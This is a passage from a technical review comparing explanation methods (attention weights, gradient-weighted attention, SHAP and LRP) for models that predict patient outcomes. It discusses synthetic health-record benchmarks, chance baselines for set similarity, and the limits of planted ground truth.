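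Applying attention to the inputs also creates a problem of scale. The LSTM multiplies each weighted input by its own learned weights, so a large learned weight can offset a small attention weight. Normalised inputs cause the same problem as in LRP, because an average measurement is close to zero and stays close to zero even when its attention weight is large.

Two patients in the study by Gandin and colleagues illustrate that attention weights don't show whether a variable raised or lowered a prediction. Both had heart failure, and in both cases oxygen saturation received the most attention. One had very low saturation only in the first hour and survived. The other's saturation did not improve, and that patient died. A doctor has to look at the measurements themselves to see the direction of the effect. Gandin and colleagues list this inability to separate positive from negative associations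 among the study's limitations.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight provides the sign that the weight lacks. In the diuretic example, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $w^\top h_t$. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore gives the last column of that table: −0.67 for the diuretic, 0.24 for pneumonia and 0.02 for the eye examination.

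Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed this idea for transformers, which have many attention tables to combine. An existing method called rollout averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the layers together. Its result is the same whichever outcome the analyst wants to explain, so the events "for" death and the events "for" survival are identical. Chefer and colleagues instead weighted each table's LRP relevance by its gradient. They simplified the method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), which uses the attention weights directly and needs no LRP. For each layer with $H$ heads, it calculates

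$$
\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R
$$

Here $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to head $h$'s table, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. The relevance table $R$ starts with a 1 for each event's relevance to itself and a 0 everywhere else. After the last layer, the artificial classification token's row in $R$ contains one score per event.

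Multiplying by $R$ accounts for information that reaches the classification token through other events. Suppose $\bar A$ has a value of 0.3 in the first layer for information passing from the infarction to pneumonia, and 0.5 in the second layer for information passing from pneumonia to the classification token. Pneumonia then scores 0.5, and the infarction scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 by that route. Using only the last layer's attention would give the infarction a score of 0.

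Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the gradient helps. Multiplying attention by the gradient cut the share of cases in which the top-scored input had the opposite effect to the one its score indicated. The share fell from 31% to 2% on Yelp reviews, from 28% to 3% on news and from 40% to 6% on questions about images. Both the sign and the size of the gradient contributed. Multiplying by the sign alone gave shares of 16%, 18% and 27%, and multiplying by the size alone gave 15%, 7% and 25%.

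Liu and colleagues kept the negative products, whereas Chefer and colleagues set them to zero. In the example, the diuretic would then score 0, as if it had played no part. To see protective events, an analyst can run the method again for the opposite outcome, which reverses the gradients and gives the diuretic 0.67. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) proposes one variant that uses the complete gradient and another that uses its absolute value. The absolute version is meant to show the attention without the classifier's influence, so it doesn't show whether an event raised or lowered the risk.

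Multiplying attention weights by their gradients does not solve the problem of mixed hidden states. Chefer and colleagues assume that each token is self-contained before the first attention layer, which is true of a transformer that receives the events' embeddings but not of attention on top of an LSTM. In the LSTM, the second step's state already contains information about the infarction, so multiplying that step's weight by a gradient still gives a score for the step, not for a single event. Like signal-take-all, the method credits the event that receives the attention and not one that only redirected it.

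Fan and colleagues rank the method among the most faithful in their deletion tests on hospital records. PyHealth, the open-source library that contains their code, implements the 2021 version. The method requires an attention layer, so a hospital with a purely recurrent model would have to add one and retrain. Fan and colleagues did this with StageNet, a recurrent network for health records, and its AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for predicting death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for predicting diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They describe the performance as comparable, but a hospital would have to decide whether a more convenient explanation is worth even a small loss of accuracy.

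## Which method finds the drivers in synthetic records where they are known?

In synthetic health records, SHAP and LRP find most of the events that determined the outcome, while dot-product attention does about as well as guessing. Cheong and colleagues generated the records, so they knew which events drove each patient's outcome. They applied all three methods to LSTMs and also applied SHAP to XGBoost.

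### How the records were made

Each record is a sequence of at most 30 events. The vocabulary has 45 tokens, loosely based on heart disease, in four classes:

- 10 adverse events, such as myocardial infarction, raise the chance of a bad outcome.
- 10 helper events, such as pneumonia and sleep apnoea, also raise it. (They help the bad outcome along.)
- 10 "unhelper" events, such as diuretics and beta blockers, lower it.
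- 15 noise events, such as foot pain and eye examinations, have no effect.

Every record contains one of seven combinations of driver events, and the remaining events are noise. In the first data set, the probability of a bad outcome depends only on which combination the record contains, not on the order of events. A random draw with that probability decides the patient's label.

| Combination | Probability of bad outcome | Example |
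|---|---|---|
| 2 adverse, 1 helper | 90% | Infarction, ventricular hypertrophy, sleep apnoea |
| 1 adverse, 2 helper | 80% | Pulmonary hypertension, alcoholism, sleep apnoea |
| 1 adverse, 1 helper | 70% | Infarction, pneumonia |
| 1 helper, 1 unhelper | 40% | Pneumonia, diuretics |
| 1 adverse, 2 unhelper | 30% | Pulmonary hypertension, diuretics, ARBs |
| 1 helper, 2 unhelper | 20% | Sleep apnoea, MRAs, beta blockers |
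| 2 unhelper | 10% | Beta blockers, ACE inhibitors |

ARBs, MRAs and ACE inhibitors are drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure. The record containing an infarction, an eye examination and pneumonia belongs in the third row, with a risk of 70%.

These seven probabilities are very nearly additive. A sum that starts at 40%, adds 20 points for each adverse event and 10 for each helper, and subtracts 15 for each unhelper gives the exact probability for six of the combinations. For the other, it gives 35% when the true probability is 40%. Hardly any of the risk depends on how events combine, so a method has few joint effects to divide among them. Addition was also the easy task in the arithmetic tests by Arras and colleagues.

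Cheong and colleagues generated 21,000 records for training, 7,000 for validation and 7,000 for testing, with the two outcomes about equally common. Each noise token makes up about 6% of all events and each driver token less than 1%. Roughly nine events in ten are noise, and an explanation method has to pick out the two or three events in a record that are not.

In the second data set, recent events count for more. If $d$ is the time from an event to the moment of prediction, the probability of a bad outcome is

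$$
P = \max\Big(0.1,\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{\text{adverse}} e^{-a d} + \sum_{\text{helper}} e^{-h d} - \sum_{\text{unhelper}} e^{-u d}\Big)\Big), \qquad 0<a<h<u<1
$$

The effect of adverse events fades slowest and that of unhelper events fastest. The outer terms keep the result between 10% and 100%.

Cheong and colleagues don't give their constants, but an example with $a = 0.1$ and $u = 0.3$ shows how the formula works. Suppose a patient received diuretics 12 steps before the prediction and ARBs 11 steps before, then developed pulmonary hypertension one step before. The three terms are 0.90 for the hypertension, −0.03 for the diuretics and −0.04 for the ARBs, so the risk is 84%. Suppose another patient had the hypertension 12 steps before the prediction, the diuretics 2 steps before and the ARBs one step before. The terms are then 0.30, −0.55 and −0.74, which add up to less than zero, so the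 formula returns its minimum of 10%. XGBoost receives only counts, so it must give both patients the same risk.

The exponential decay comes from *A Predictive Model for Medical Events Based on Contextual Embedding* (Farhan, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which used it to give recent events more weight when predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital admission. Farhan and colleagues used the same decay constant for all events and chose the weighting for convenience, without deriving it from how diseases progress.

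Each term in the formula depends only on how long ago one event happened, so order matters only through recency. No event changes the effect of a later one, as an organ transplant changes the effect of a later fever. Signal-take-all, the usual LRP rule for gates, can miss events that act this way, so this data set does not test for that problem.

### How well the models predicted

The LSTM was small, with a hidden state of 16 numbers. Cheong and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest AUC on the validation records.

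| Data | Model | Training AUC | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-free | XGBoost | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Order-free | LSTM | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Order-dependent | XGBoost | 0.897 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Order-dependent | LSTM | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.876 |

The LSTM's AUC of 0.828 is about as high as the order-free data allow. The labels are random draws, so even a patient with a 90% risk has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the bad outcome. If the seven combinations are equally common, a model that predicted every patient's true probability would have an AUC of 0.827. Cheong and colleagues don't report this ceiling, but it follows from their table of probabilities. The LSTM reached it, so it is unlikely to have relied much on noise. If a method explains the LSTM poorly, the problem is probably in the method.

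XGBoost's training AUC of 0.882 is well above the ceiling for any rule that predicts the random draws, so XGBoost must have memorised some of its training labels.

### Set similarity

To score an explanation, Cheong and colleagues count the patient's true driver events, $N$, take the $N$ events to which the method gave the highest importance, and calculate

$$
\text{set similarity} = \frac{\text{number of true drivers among the top } N}{N}
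$$

For the patient with an infarction, an eye examination and pneumonia, $N$ is 2. A method that ranks the infarction first and the eye examination second scores 0.5. With two drivers, the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and with three they are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The measure ignores the order within the top $N$ and the sign of each score, so a method's result would not fall if it wrongly presented diuretics as raising the risk.

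These are the averages over the test patients:

| Model and method | Order-free data | Order-dependent data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 |
| LSTM, LRP | 0.993 | 0.818 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.85 | 0.526 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.178 | 0.117 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.723 |

SHAP and LRP made very few mistakes on the order-free data. A score of 0.993 is equivalent to one wrong event in about one patient in 60. But individual scores ranged from 0 to 1 for every method on the LSTM, so SHAP and LRP each gave at least one patient an explanation that contained no drivers.

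On the order-dependent data, SHAP and LRP were completely right for most patients, but a minority with poor scores pulled the averages down. Some of those poor scores may be due to the measure rather than the explanations. With the constants used above, a diuretic taken 20 steps before the prediction changes the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but it still counts as a driver. A faithful method could reasonably rank it no higher than noise, and would score lower as a result.

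LRP's lead of 0.013 over SHAP on these data is too small to justify preferring it. Cheong and colleagues report one score per method, with a single background set for SHAP. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated SHAP calculations on the same trained models with five different background sets of 100 records. For one person refused a loan, two runs shared none of their top three features. On their smaller data sets, retraining the models with different random seeds generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background set did, while on the larger ones redrawing the background set had more effect. Their data were ordinary tables with 8 to 16 columns, so the size of the effect may differ for an LSTM.

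Cheong and colleagues treat LRP and SHAP as equally good and suggest choosing by speed. They recommend LRP when a doctor needs an answer during an operation or in urgent care, and see little reason to avoid the slower SHAP when a hospital is selecting discharged patients for follow-up.

### What a random ranking would score

Hwang and colleagues argue that overlap between rankings is hard to interpret without a random baseline. Cheong and colleagues do not report one for set similarity, but it is easy to calculate from the design of their test, and it is very different for the two models.

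The LSTM's explanation ranks only the events in the patient's record. If a record has $T$ events and $N$ of them are drivers, each place in a random top $N$ has a chance of $N/T$ of holding a driver, so the expected score is

$$
\frac{N}{T}
$$

The chance score is 0.1 for three drivers among 30 events, and 0.3 for three among 10. The published token frequencies suggest that an average record has between 15 and 30 events, so chance is roughly 0.1 to 0.25. Dot-product attention scored 0.178 and 0.117, both within that range.

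For XGBoost, the explanation ranks all 45 codes, whether or not the patient has them, and the 30 driver codes are the correct answer. A random top 30 contains 20 drivers on average, which is a score of 20/30, or 0.67. The score cannot fall below 0.5, because there are only 15 noise codes to fill the 30 places.

XGBoost's score of 0.79 means that about 24 of its top 30 codes were drivers, compared with an average of 20 for random rankings. On the order-dependent data, its score of 0.723 means that about 22 were drivers. The number of drivers in a single random ranking is typically within 1.5 of the average, so for any one patient a score of 0.723 is hard to distinguish from chance.

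The scores can be put on a common scale on which chance is 0 and a perfect explanation is 1, by subtracting the chance level $c$ and dividing by $1-c$. Taking 0.15 as chance for the LSTM gives:

| Model and method | Order-free, adjusted | Order-dependent, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, LRP | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.03 | −0.04 |
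| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.37 | 0.17 |

After the adjustment, self-attention scores higher than XGBoost with SHAP at explaining patients in the order-dependent data, although its unadjusted score is much lower (0.526 against 0.723).

I don't think the adjustment makes the two models comparable, because their tasks differed. XGBoost's correct answers are the same 30 codes for every patient, while the LSTM's change from patient to patient. A fixed list with those 30 codes at the top would score a perfect 1.0 on XGBoost's task for all 7,000 test patients without explaining any of them. A fairer comparison would rank only the events each patient had, for both models, but Cheong and colleagues don't report one. These scores therefore don't establish their conclusion that an LSTM with SHAP or LRP explains individual patients better than XGBoost, though it may be true, particularly where order matters.

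The comparison also changes both the model and the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP can identify different features as important in different types of model, even when the models predict equally well. A low score for XGBoost could therefore mean that SHAP explained the model badly, or that it correctly explained a model that used the wrong codes.

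### Credit for events that never happened

In one order-dependent record that Cheong and colleagues print in full, SHAP applied to XGBoost assigned values to several events that were not in the record and wrongly credited noise such as an eye examination.

The reason lies in the background set. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, the SHAP value of a code is

$$
\phi = w\,(x - m)
$$

where $w$ is the code's weight, $x$ is its count in this patient's record and $m$ is its average count in the background. In the order-free data, a given unhelper code appears in about one record in ten, so $m$ is 0.1. With a weight of −1, a patient who has the code gets a score of −0.9 for it, and a patient who doesn't gets +0.1. A patient with none of the ten unhelper codes gets ten such scores. They add up to +1.0, a larger amount than any single event contributes in this example.

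A patient without protective treatment can reasonably have a higher predicted risk than average. But spreading the credit over ten small scores makes set similarity a hard test for XGBoost. Any patient has two or three drivers and lacks at least 27 others, each of which should get only a tiny score. Noise codes are far more common, at roughly one to one and a half occurrences each per record. If the trees have memorised the equivalent of a 0.1 weight for a noise code, its absence scores 0.1 or more, as much as the absence of a real driver. This probably explains why XGBoost came within 0.01 of the best possible AUC but still mixed noise with drivers in its explanations. Boosted trees don't simply add up their inputs, so these figures are only a guide.

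Explaining XGBoost against an empty record would remove all credit for absent events, leaving only the patient's own events to rank. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that with a baseline of all zeros, any yes-or-no feature whose value is zero gets a contribution of zero. But the reference would then be a patient with no events, and no such patient exists in these data.

Sometimes an absent event is the reason for a prediction. In a later study, *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 life histories from birth to the sixteenth birthday, modelled on a Danish cohort. Each history records three kinds of childhood adversity year by year: Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic. Under one of their rules, a person gets the disease only if the first Dynamic event comes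 before the first Loss event.

One healthy person had a Loss event with no Dynamic event before it. In that person's SHAP values, the Loss event raised the predicted risk and the missing Dynamic events lowered it. Both contributions are correct under the rule, and a list of only the events that happened would have left out the reason this person was healthy. Absent events also received credit in the neural networks because these models, like XGBoost, were given an entry for every year, including zeros. The effect was most noticeable for XGBoost.

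The LSTM that Cheong and colleagues used can also respond to a missing diuretic, but its attributions can't show this because the missing drug has no input to receive one. The researchers consider XGBoost's explicit treatment of absence an advantage when the order of events matters little.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found the same gap in explanations of image classifiers. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of a similar breed, but ordinary attributions can highlight only what is in the picture. They therefore calculate the score for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs. If another breed's snout gets a negative attribution, its absence may count in favour of a setter. They warn that attributions are noisy, so a negative attribution alone doesn't guarantee this.

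An analyst could explain the LSTM's predictions for patients who did take diuretics. Consistently negative scores for the drug would suggest that the model treats a record without diuretics as riskier. This describes the model in general, so the analyst would still have to work out how much the missing drug mattered for a particular patient.

### Rankings over the whole population

Cheong and colleagues also averaged the scores over many patients to rank the 45 tokens globally. They expected unhelper and adverse events to share the top places, followed by helpers and then noise. Helpers should rank lower because they appear in most of the combinations, including low-risk ones, and so are less informative about the outcome.

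On the order-free data, SHAP on the LSTM gave exactly this pattern. LRP ranked the adverse events first, followed by a mixture of unhelpers and helpers. Both methods gave noise almost no importance, and scores dropped sharply where the noise began, so an analyst could separate it from the drivers without knowing beforehand which tokens were which. Average dot-product attention was almost the same for all 45 tokens. Self-attention separated drivers from noise better than dot-product attention did, but less clearly than SHAP or LRP.

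For XGBoost, SHAP ranked the classes in roughly the right order, but the scores tapered off gradually, with no clear cutoff where the noise began. The analysts could draw that cutoff more easily with information gain, which measures how much splitting on a code improves the trees' fit, but they preferred SHAP for ranking the drivers against each other.

On the order-dependent data, XGBoost still identified the adverse and unhelper events but separated helpers from noise poorly. SHAP and LRP on the LSTM still separated drivers from noise clearly, but the three driver classes overlapped more, as expected when an event's effect depends on its date. Self-attention separated drivers from noise less clearly, and dot-product attention again failed to separate the classes.

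The global rankings are better evidence about XGBoost than its set similarity scores, because the correct global ranking should be the same for every patient. Like the scores, the rankings show that SHAP explanations of XGBoost contained more noise than those of the LSTM.

### Explanations can get worse as predictions improve

XGBoost adds trees in rounds, and Cheong and colleagues evaluated its predictions and explanations after each one. On the order-dependent validation records, set similarity peaked at 0.764 in round 11. The AUC kept rising until round 19, when set similarity was down to 0.723. Choosing the model with the best AUC, as is usual, would therefore have meant choosing one with worse explanations than the round 11 model.

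The score's margin above the chance level of 0.67 fell from 0.097 to 0.056, a loss of about 40%. The paper describes the drop as roughly 5% because it measures it against the full score. The likely cause is memorisation, since later trees have less of the real rule left to learn and more opportunity to fit chance patterns in the training labels. Nine events in ten are noise, so many of those patterns will involve noise codes. Slower learning and stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated models, did not remove the decline.

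For the small LSTM, trained at a learning rate of 0.0003, explanations did not deteriorate in this way. A decline similar to XGBoost's appeared when the embeddings doubled from 8 to 16 numbers and the learning rate rose to 0.001, with the hidden state still at 16. By a rough count, the network grew from 2,000 to 2,900 parameters, which is still tiny, so an LSTM does not have to be large to have this problem. Because the size and the learning rate changed together, the experiment does not show which caused the decline.

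They advise shrinking the network and strengthening the regularisation until predictions become noticeably worse, then keeping the smallest version that still predicts well. They also suggest checking set similarity during training to decide when to stop. The first approach works for any data set, but the second requires a list of the true drivers, which nobody has for real patients. As a substitute, they propose using known risk factors or codes known to be irrelevant.

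These curves may not directly reflect what the model was learning. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test in which models had to rely increasingly on a planted feature, such as a watermark, to become more accurate during training. Attributions to that feature should therefore have risen with accuracy. SHAP scores for a watermark rose most consistently, but the rise was very slight or noisy for the other methods and features. The falling scores that Cheong and colleagues observed could likewise come partly from the explanation method. For XGBoost, memorisation is the more likely explanation, because its training AUC ended far above its test AUC.

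An analyst can also track how explanations change during training without knowing the drivers. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) trained two small text transformers for five passes through the data (epochs) and measured how much the ranking of words by attribution changed from one epoch to the next. Dhayalkar then marked the first epoch after which these changes stayed small, which was epoch 3 in every run. Accuracy then was within about two percentage points of its peak.

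The agreement on epoch 3 means little, because it follows from the definition of "small". A change counted as small if its average over two epochs was no larger than the median change in the run. With four changes, any run whose changes shrink steadily reaches that threshold at epoch 3, whatever the model or the data.

Dhayalkar also planted a shortcut in 80% of the training texts by adding a marker that matched the correct label. The marker's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on clean texts stayed high. Attributions can therefore stabilize while the model relies on a shortcut, so their stability is a poor substitute for checking them against known drivers.

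### Smaller vocabularies and simpler rules than in practice

A vocabulary of forty-five tokens is very small, given that thousands of medical codes are in use. A larger vocabulary needs more embeddings and therefore a larger network, and Cheong and colleagues saw explanations deteriorate in larger networks. They leave the combination of a larger vocabulary and a larger network to further work, and suggest that grouping similar codes could help. Their records imitate insurance claims, which contain codes but no measured values, so they also leave open whether the results hold for hospital records with laboratory tests and vital signs.

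Both models had AUCs above 0.8. Cheong and colleagues assume that explanations get worse when a model predicts less well, but they did not test this, and many clinical models have lower AUCs.

They left out full transformers partly because their real data set, insurance claims used to predict infections, was too small to train one well, and existing pretrained transformers were built for hospital records. They also argue that a transformer's attention heads describe how events relate to one another instead of how each event relates to the prediction. The self-attention scores of 0.85 and 0.526 therefore don't show how well attention in a full transformer would do. The scores also don't cover gradient-weighted attention, which worked much better than raw weights in other studies.

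The rules were simple, and Coupland and colleagues found that SHAP becomes harder to trust as rules get more complicated. They used twelve rules of four types: events in a critical period, repeated events, events in a certain order, and events close together in time. Under most rules, about 2% of people had the disease. In the training data, they switched 10% of the positive labels to negative and the same number of negative labels to positive. They left the test labels unchanged, so a model that learned a rule could predict them perfectly.

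The study compared XGBoost and logistic regression with four neural networks, including an LSTM with attention. Its main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is a stricter test than the AUC when an outcome is rare. On a rule that required two Dynamic events before the first Loss event, the LSTM reached 99.96% and XGBoost 90.63%. On a rule that required Loss and SES events within four years of each other at least twice, XGBoost reached 98.15% and the LSTM 59.82%. An LSTM is therefore not always the better choice when timing matters.

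For a simple rule that gave earlier Loss events more weight, the SHAP values showed the right variable and the right ages. They were much less reliable for a rule in which a Dynamic event had to come before a Loss event and an SES event cancelled the effect. InceptionTime, a convolutional network, predicted this second outcome almost perfectly, at 99.98%. But for a person with the disease, its SHAP values were negative for every Dynamic event, which wrongly implied that these events lowered the risk, although the rule required one for the disease to occur. The SHAP values for XGBoost were positive for some Dynamic events and negative for others, although only the first event mattered.

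This reversal is a more serious failure than a missed driver, and set similarity, which ignores signs, would not detect it. A network that scored 99.98% must be using the Dynamic events in some way, so either SHAP misdescribed the network or no single number per event could describe how the rule works. Coupland and colleagues compared the SHAP values with the rules by eye, using population plots and a few individuals, so they can't say how often such reversals happen. They also didn't test LRP or attention weights on these rules.

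## How far can a synthetic ground truth be trusted?

In a synthetic test, an explanation counts as correct when it highlights the events that the designer planted. This is fair only if the model uses those events. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a Python package that generates time series and records where each planted pattern lies, states the usual assumption that a model probably relies on the planted pattern if it predicts the outcomes accurately and nothing else separates them. The assumption can fail if the data contain more signal than the model needs, or if the generator left some other difference between the outcomes.

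### A model may need only part of the signal

Suppose every synthetic patient with an infarction also has a catheterisation code, and the designer counts both as drivers. If the model uses only the infarction, a faithful explanation assigns no relevance to the catheterisation, which can halve the explanation's set similarity score.

Models trained on real data can also rely on only part of the relevant evidence. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise right bundle branch block, a conduction fault of the heart, from 12-lead electrocardiograms. The explanations showed that one network relied almost entirely on a single lead, although cardiologists commonly use criteria from other leads as well.

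Attribution methods also differ in how they treat duplicated signals. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) gave a forecasting model two noisy copies of the same signal and six irrelevant variables. They measured how much accuracy the model lost without both copies, then checked how much of that loss each method attributed to the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one variable at a time attributed 50% of the loss to the pair, and Shapley values attributed 104%, which is the full amount within sampling error.

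The 50% comes from squaring the error. If the model averages the two copies, removing one halves its forecast, so the squared error is a quarter of what it would be with both removed. The losses from removing each copy separately therefore add up to half. A Shapley value also counts the case in which the other copy is already gone, where the loss is three quarters. Averaging the two cases gives each copy a half, so the pair gets everything. Both methods describe the model correctly, but a list of planted drivers can't show that they measure different things.

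The records of Cheong and colleagues contain a little of this redundancy. Only one of their seven combinations has two adverse events, so a model that detects both could predict the 90% risk without using the helper event. Accuracy is some evidence that a model uses most of the drivers in their data, because a model that missed many of them could not have matched the LSTM's AUC.

### The generator may leave other clues

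Synthetic records for different outcomes sometimes differ in ways the designer did not plan. If the designer adds three drivers to each high-risk record and two to each low-risk one, along with the same number of noise events, the high-risk records are longer, and a model could tell the two groups apart just by counting events.

Preparing the data can cause the same problem. Suppose an analyst generates series of random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds 2 to a stretch covering 20% of each series in one class and 40% in the other. If the analyst then rescales each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the background averages about −0.31 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. A network could classify most of the series using only the background, which the answer key marks as irrelevant.

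In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) standardised series of this kind and trained two networks on them. Both networks classified every test series correctly, but for the class with the longer stretch, integrated gradients found the planted steps slightly less well than chance. Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions concentrated on the points where the level changes, which is a sensible way to measure the length of a stretch. If they standardised each series separately, this would have shifted the background, which is another possible reason for the low score. In either case, the network could be right and the explanation faithful even though the score is close to zero.

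A designer can look for such clues by replacing the planted stretch with noise after all preprocessing, then training a new model. If the new model still beats chance, the data contain a shortcut. This test doesn't detect redundancy.

### The case against a fixed answer key

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object in general to judging explanations against a ground truth. They argue that an explanation should depend on the model, which they call model relativism, so a good measure shouldn't give the same explanation a high score whatever the model does. They also want explanations to depend on the individual case, which they call local contextualisation.

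Common measures check whether an explanation picks the right inputs, in the right order and with the right signs. For a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two inputs, an explanation that ranks the first input above the second and gives both a positive sign gets a full score. It would get the same score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these models behave very differently.

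Set similarity is a measure of this type, since its key does not depend on what the model learned. For XGBoost, Cheong and colleagues also used the same 30 codes as the key for every patient, which violates local contextualisation.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), applies the argument to models that make nearly the same predictions by different means. Explanations are most useful for telling such models apart, but scoring them against the same ground truth favors methods that hide the differences.

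Their alternative, AXE, needs no ground truth. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest for a patient, finds the patients most similar on those inputs alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the patient. They tested AXE on ten models built to base decisions on race or sex while causing SHAP or LIME to give misleading explanations. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten. Two measures based on altering the inputs failed to do this for three and seven of the models, respectively.

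However, AXE measures whether an input predicts the model's output, and an input can do that even if the model doesn't use it. If every infarction comes with a catheterisation, AXE scores both codes equally, even if the model uses only one. AXE also compares patients on fixed table columns, which event sequences don't have, and Rawal and colleagues restrict their work to tables.

Baer accepts that shortcuts can undermine a synthetic test but defends such tests as a sanity check, because their designers control how the data are generated. This seems fair if the planted events are the only clue the model can use, and if the model needs nearly all of them to reach its accuracy. Many published tests, including the largest one for time series, fail the second condition.

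### Seventy data sets with 50 variables each

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 data sets by combining ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background series. Each sample has 50 variables at 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to the informative values in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. In the Middle Box layout, the informative values form a rectangle in the centre of the grid of variables and time steps. Other layouts move or shrink the box, or confine the signal to a few steps or a few variables.

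They trained LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%. They compared random scores with ten attribution methods, which included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and Shapley value sampling, but not LRP or attention weights.

For each method, they took the highest-scored values until these held a given percentage of the total attribution, and replaced them with new draws from the original distribution. They could do this because they had generated the data themselves. It reduces the risk that accuracy falls merely because the altered samples look strange to the model. They then compared the selected values $H$ with the planted values $G$, counting each value by its attribution $R$:

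$$
\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H\cap G} R}{\sum_{H} R}, \qquad
\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H\cap G} R}{\sum_{G} R}
$$

A method loses precision when it highlights noise and recall when it misses planted values. Weighting matters because attributions fall off so steeply that neighbours in the ranking can have very different scores.

The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables within them. If one variable at a step had a high score, almost all 50 variables at that step did. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. For LSTMs, removing the highest-scored values reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. The methods with the steepest falls in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not guarantee a good explanation.

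Turbé and colleagues criticise the benchmark for assuming that a model uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. That assumption is weak. For the Middle Box data with plain Gaussian noise, a short calculation shows that averaging any three informative values is enough to classify about 96% of the samples correctly, and the box contains at least 875 such values. A model could therefore ignore nearly the whole box and still pass the 95% threshold, so low recall is weak evidence of a poor explanation.

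High accuracy doesn't guarantee precision either. A model that added up all 2,500 values, noise included, would almost never be wrong, because the planted signal would shift the total by at least 17 standard deviations. An explanation that highlighted every variable would be faithful to that model but would fail the benchmark.

### Rescaling in two steps

Ismail and colleagues also proposed a repair, temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any attribution method $R$:

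1. Set all the variables at step $t$ to zero, recalculate the attributions, and add up how much they changed. This gives the step a score, $\Delta_t$.
2. If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, set one variable $i$ to zero at a time and add up the changes again. This gives the variable a score, $\Delta_i$.
3. Multiply the two: $R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta_i \times \Delta_t$.

The method uses attributions to find the right step, which they do fairly well, and then compares the variables within that step against each other.

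The results below compare simple gradients with DeepSHAP on a temporal convolutional network. A good method should have a large area under the precision–recall curve and a small area under the accuracy curve, since removing the values it scores highest should quickly lower accuracy.

| Method | Middle Box: precision–recall area | Middle Box: accuracy area | Moving Box: precision–recall area | Moving Box: accuracy area |
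|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 95.4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 84.0 |

The last column is the most informative. It doesn't depend on the answer key, and the network is the same in every row, so the plain gradient must have missed values that the network was using. The attribution methods therefore caused at least part of the original failure, though the improved scores are still low.

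Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, or GradientSHAP, which also adds noise. Ismail and colleagues suspect that noise in SmoothGrad's scores makes the changes hard to measure. Rescaling also takes more computation. A sample of 50 by 50 values needs up to 2,550 attribution calculations instead of one, or about 300 if only a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. A version that scores steps and variables independently needs 100.

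### Why coded events are easier

These failures need not contradict SHAP and LRP's near-perfect scores on the order-free records of Cheong and colleagues. Each step in those records holds one token, so a method that finds the right step has found the right event. The analyst adds up the scores of the token's embedding numbers, so how a method divides the score among them doesn't affect the total.

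Ismail and colleagues' own results support this explanation. They fed images of handwritten digits, arranged in several forms, to temporal convolutional networks. With 784 steps of one value each, the attributions traced the digit clearly. With 28 values per step, or even just two, the attributions were harder to read. Ismail and colleagues call the exact mechanism an open question. Since each form of the data required a new network, the comparison doesn't separate the form's effect on the network from its effect on the explanation.

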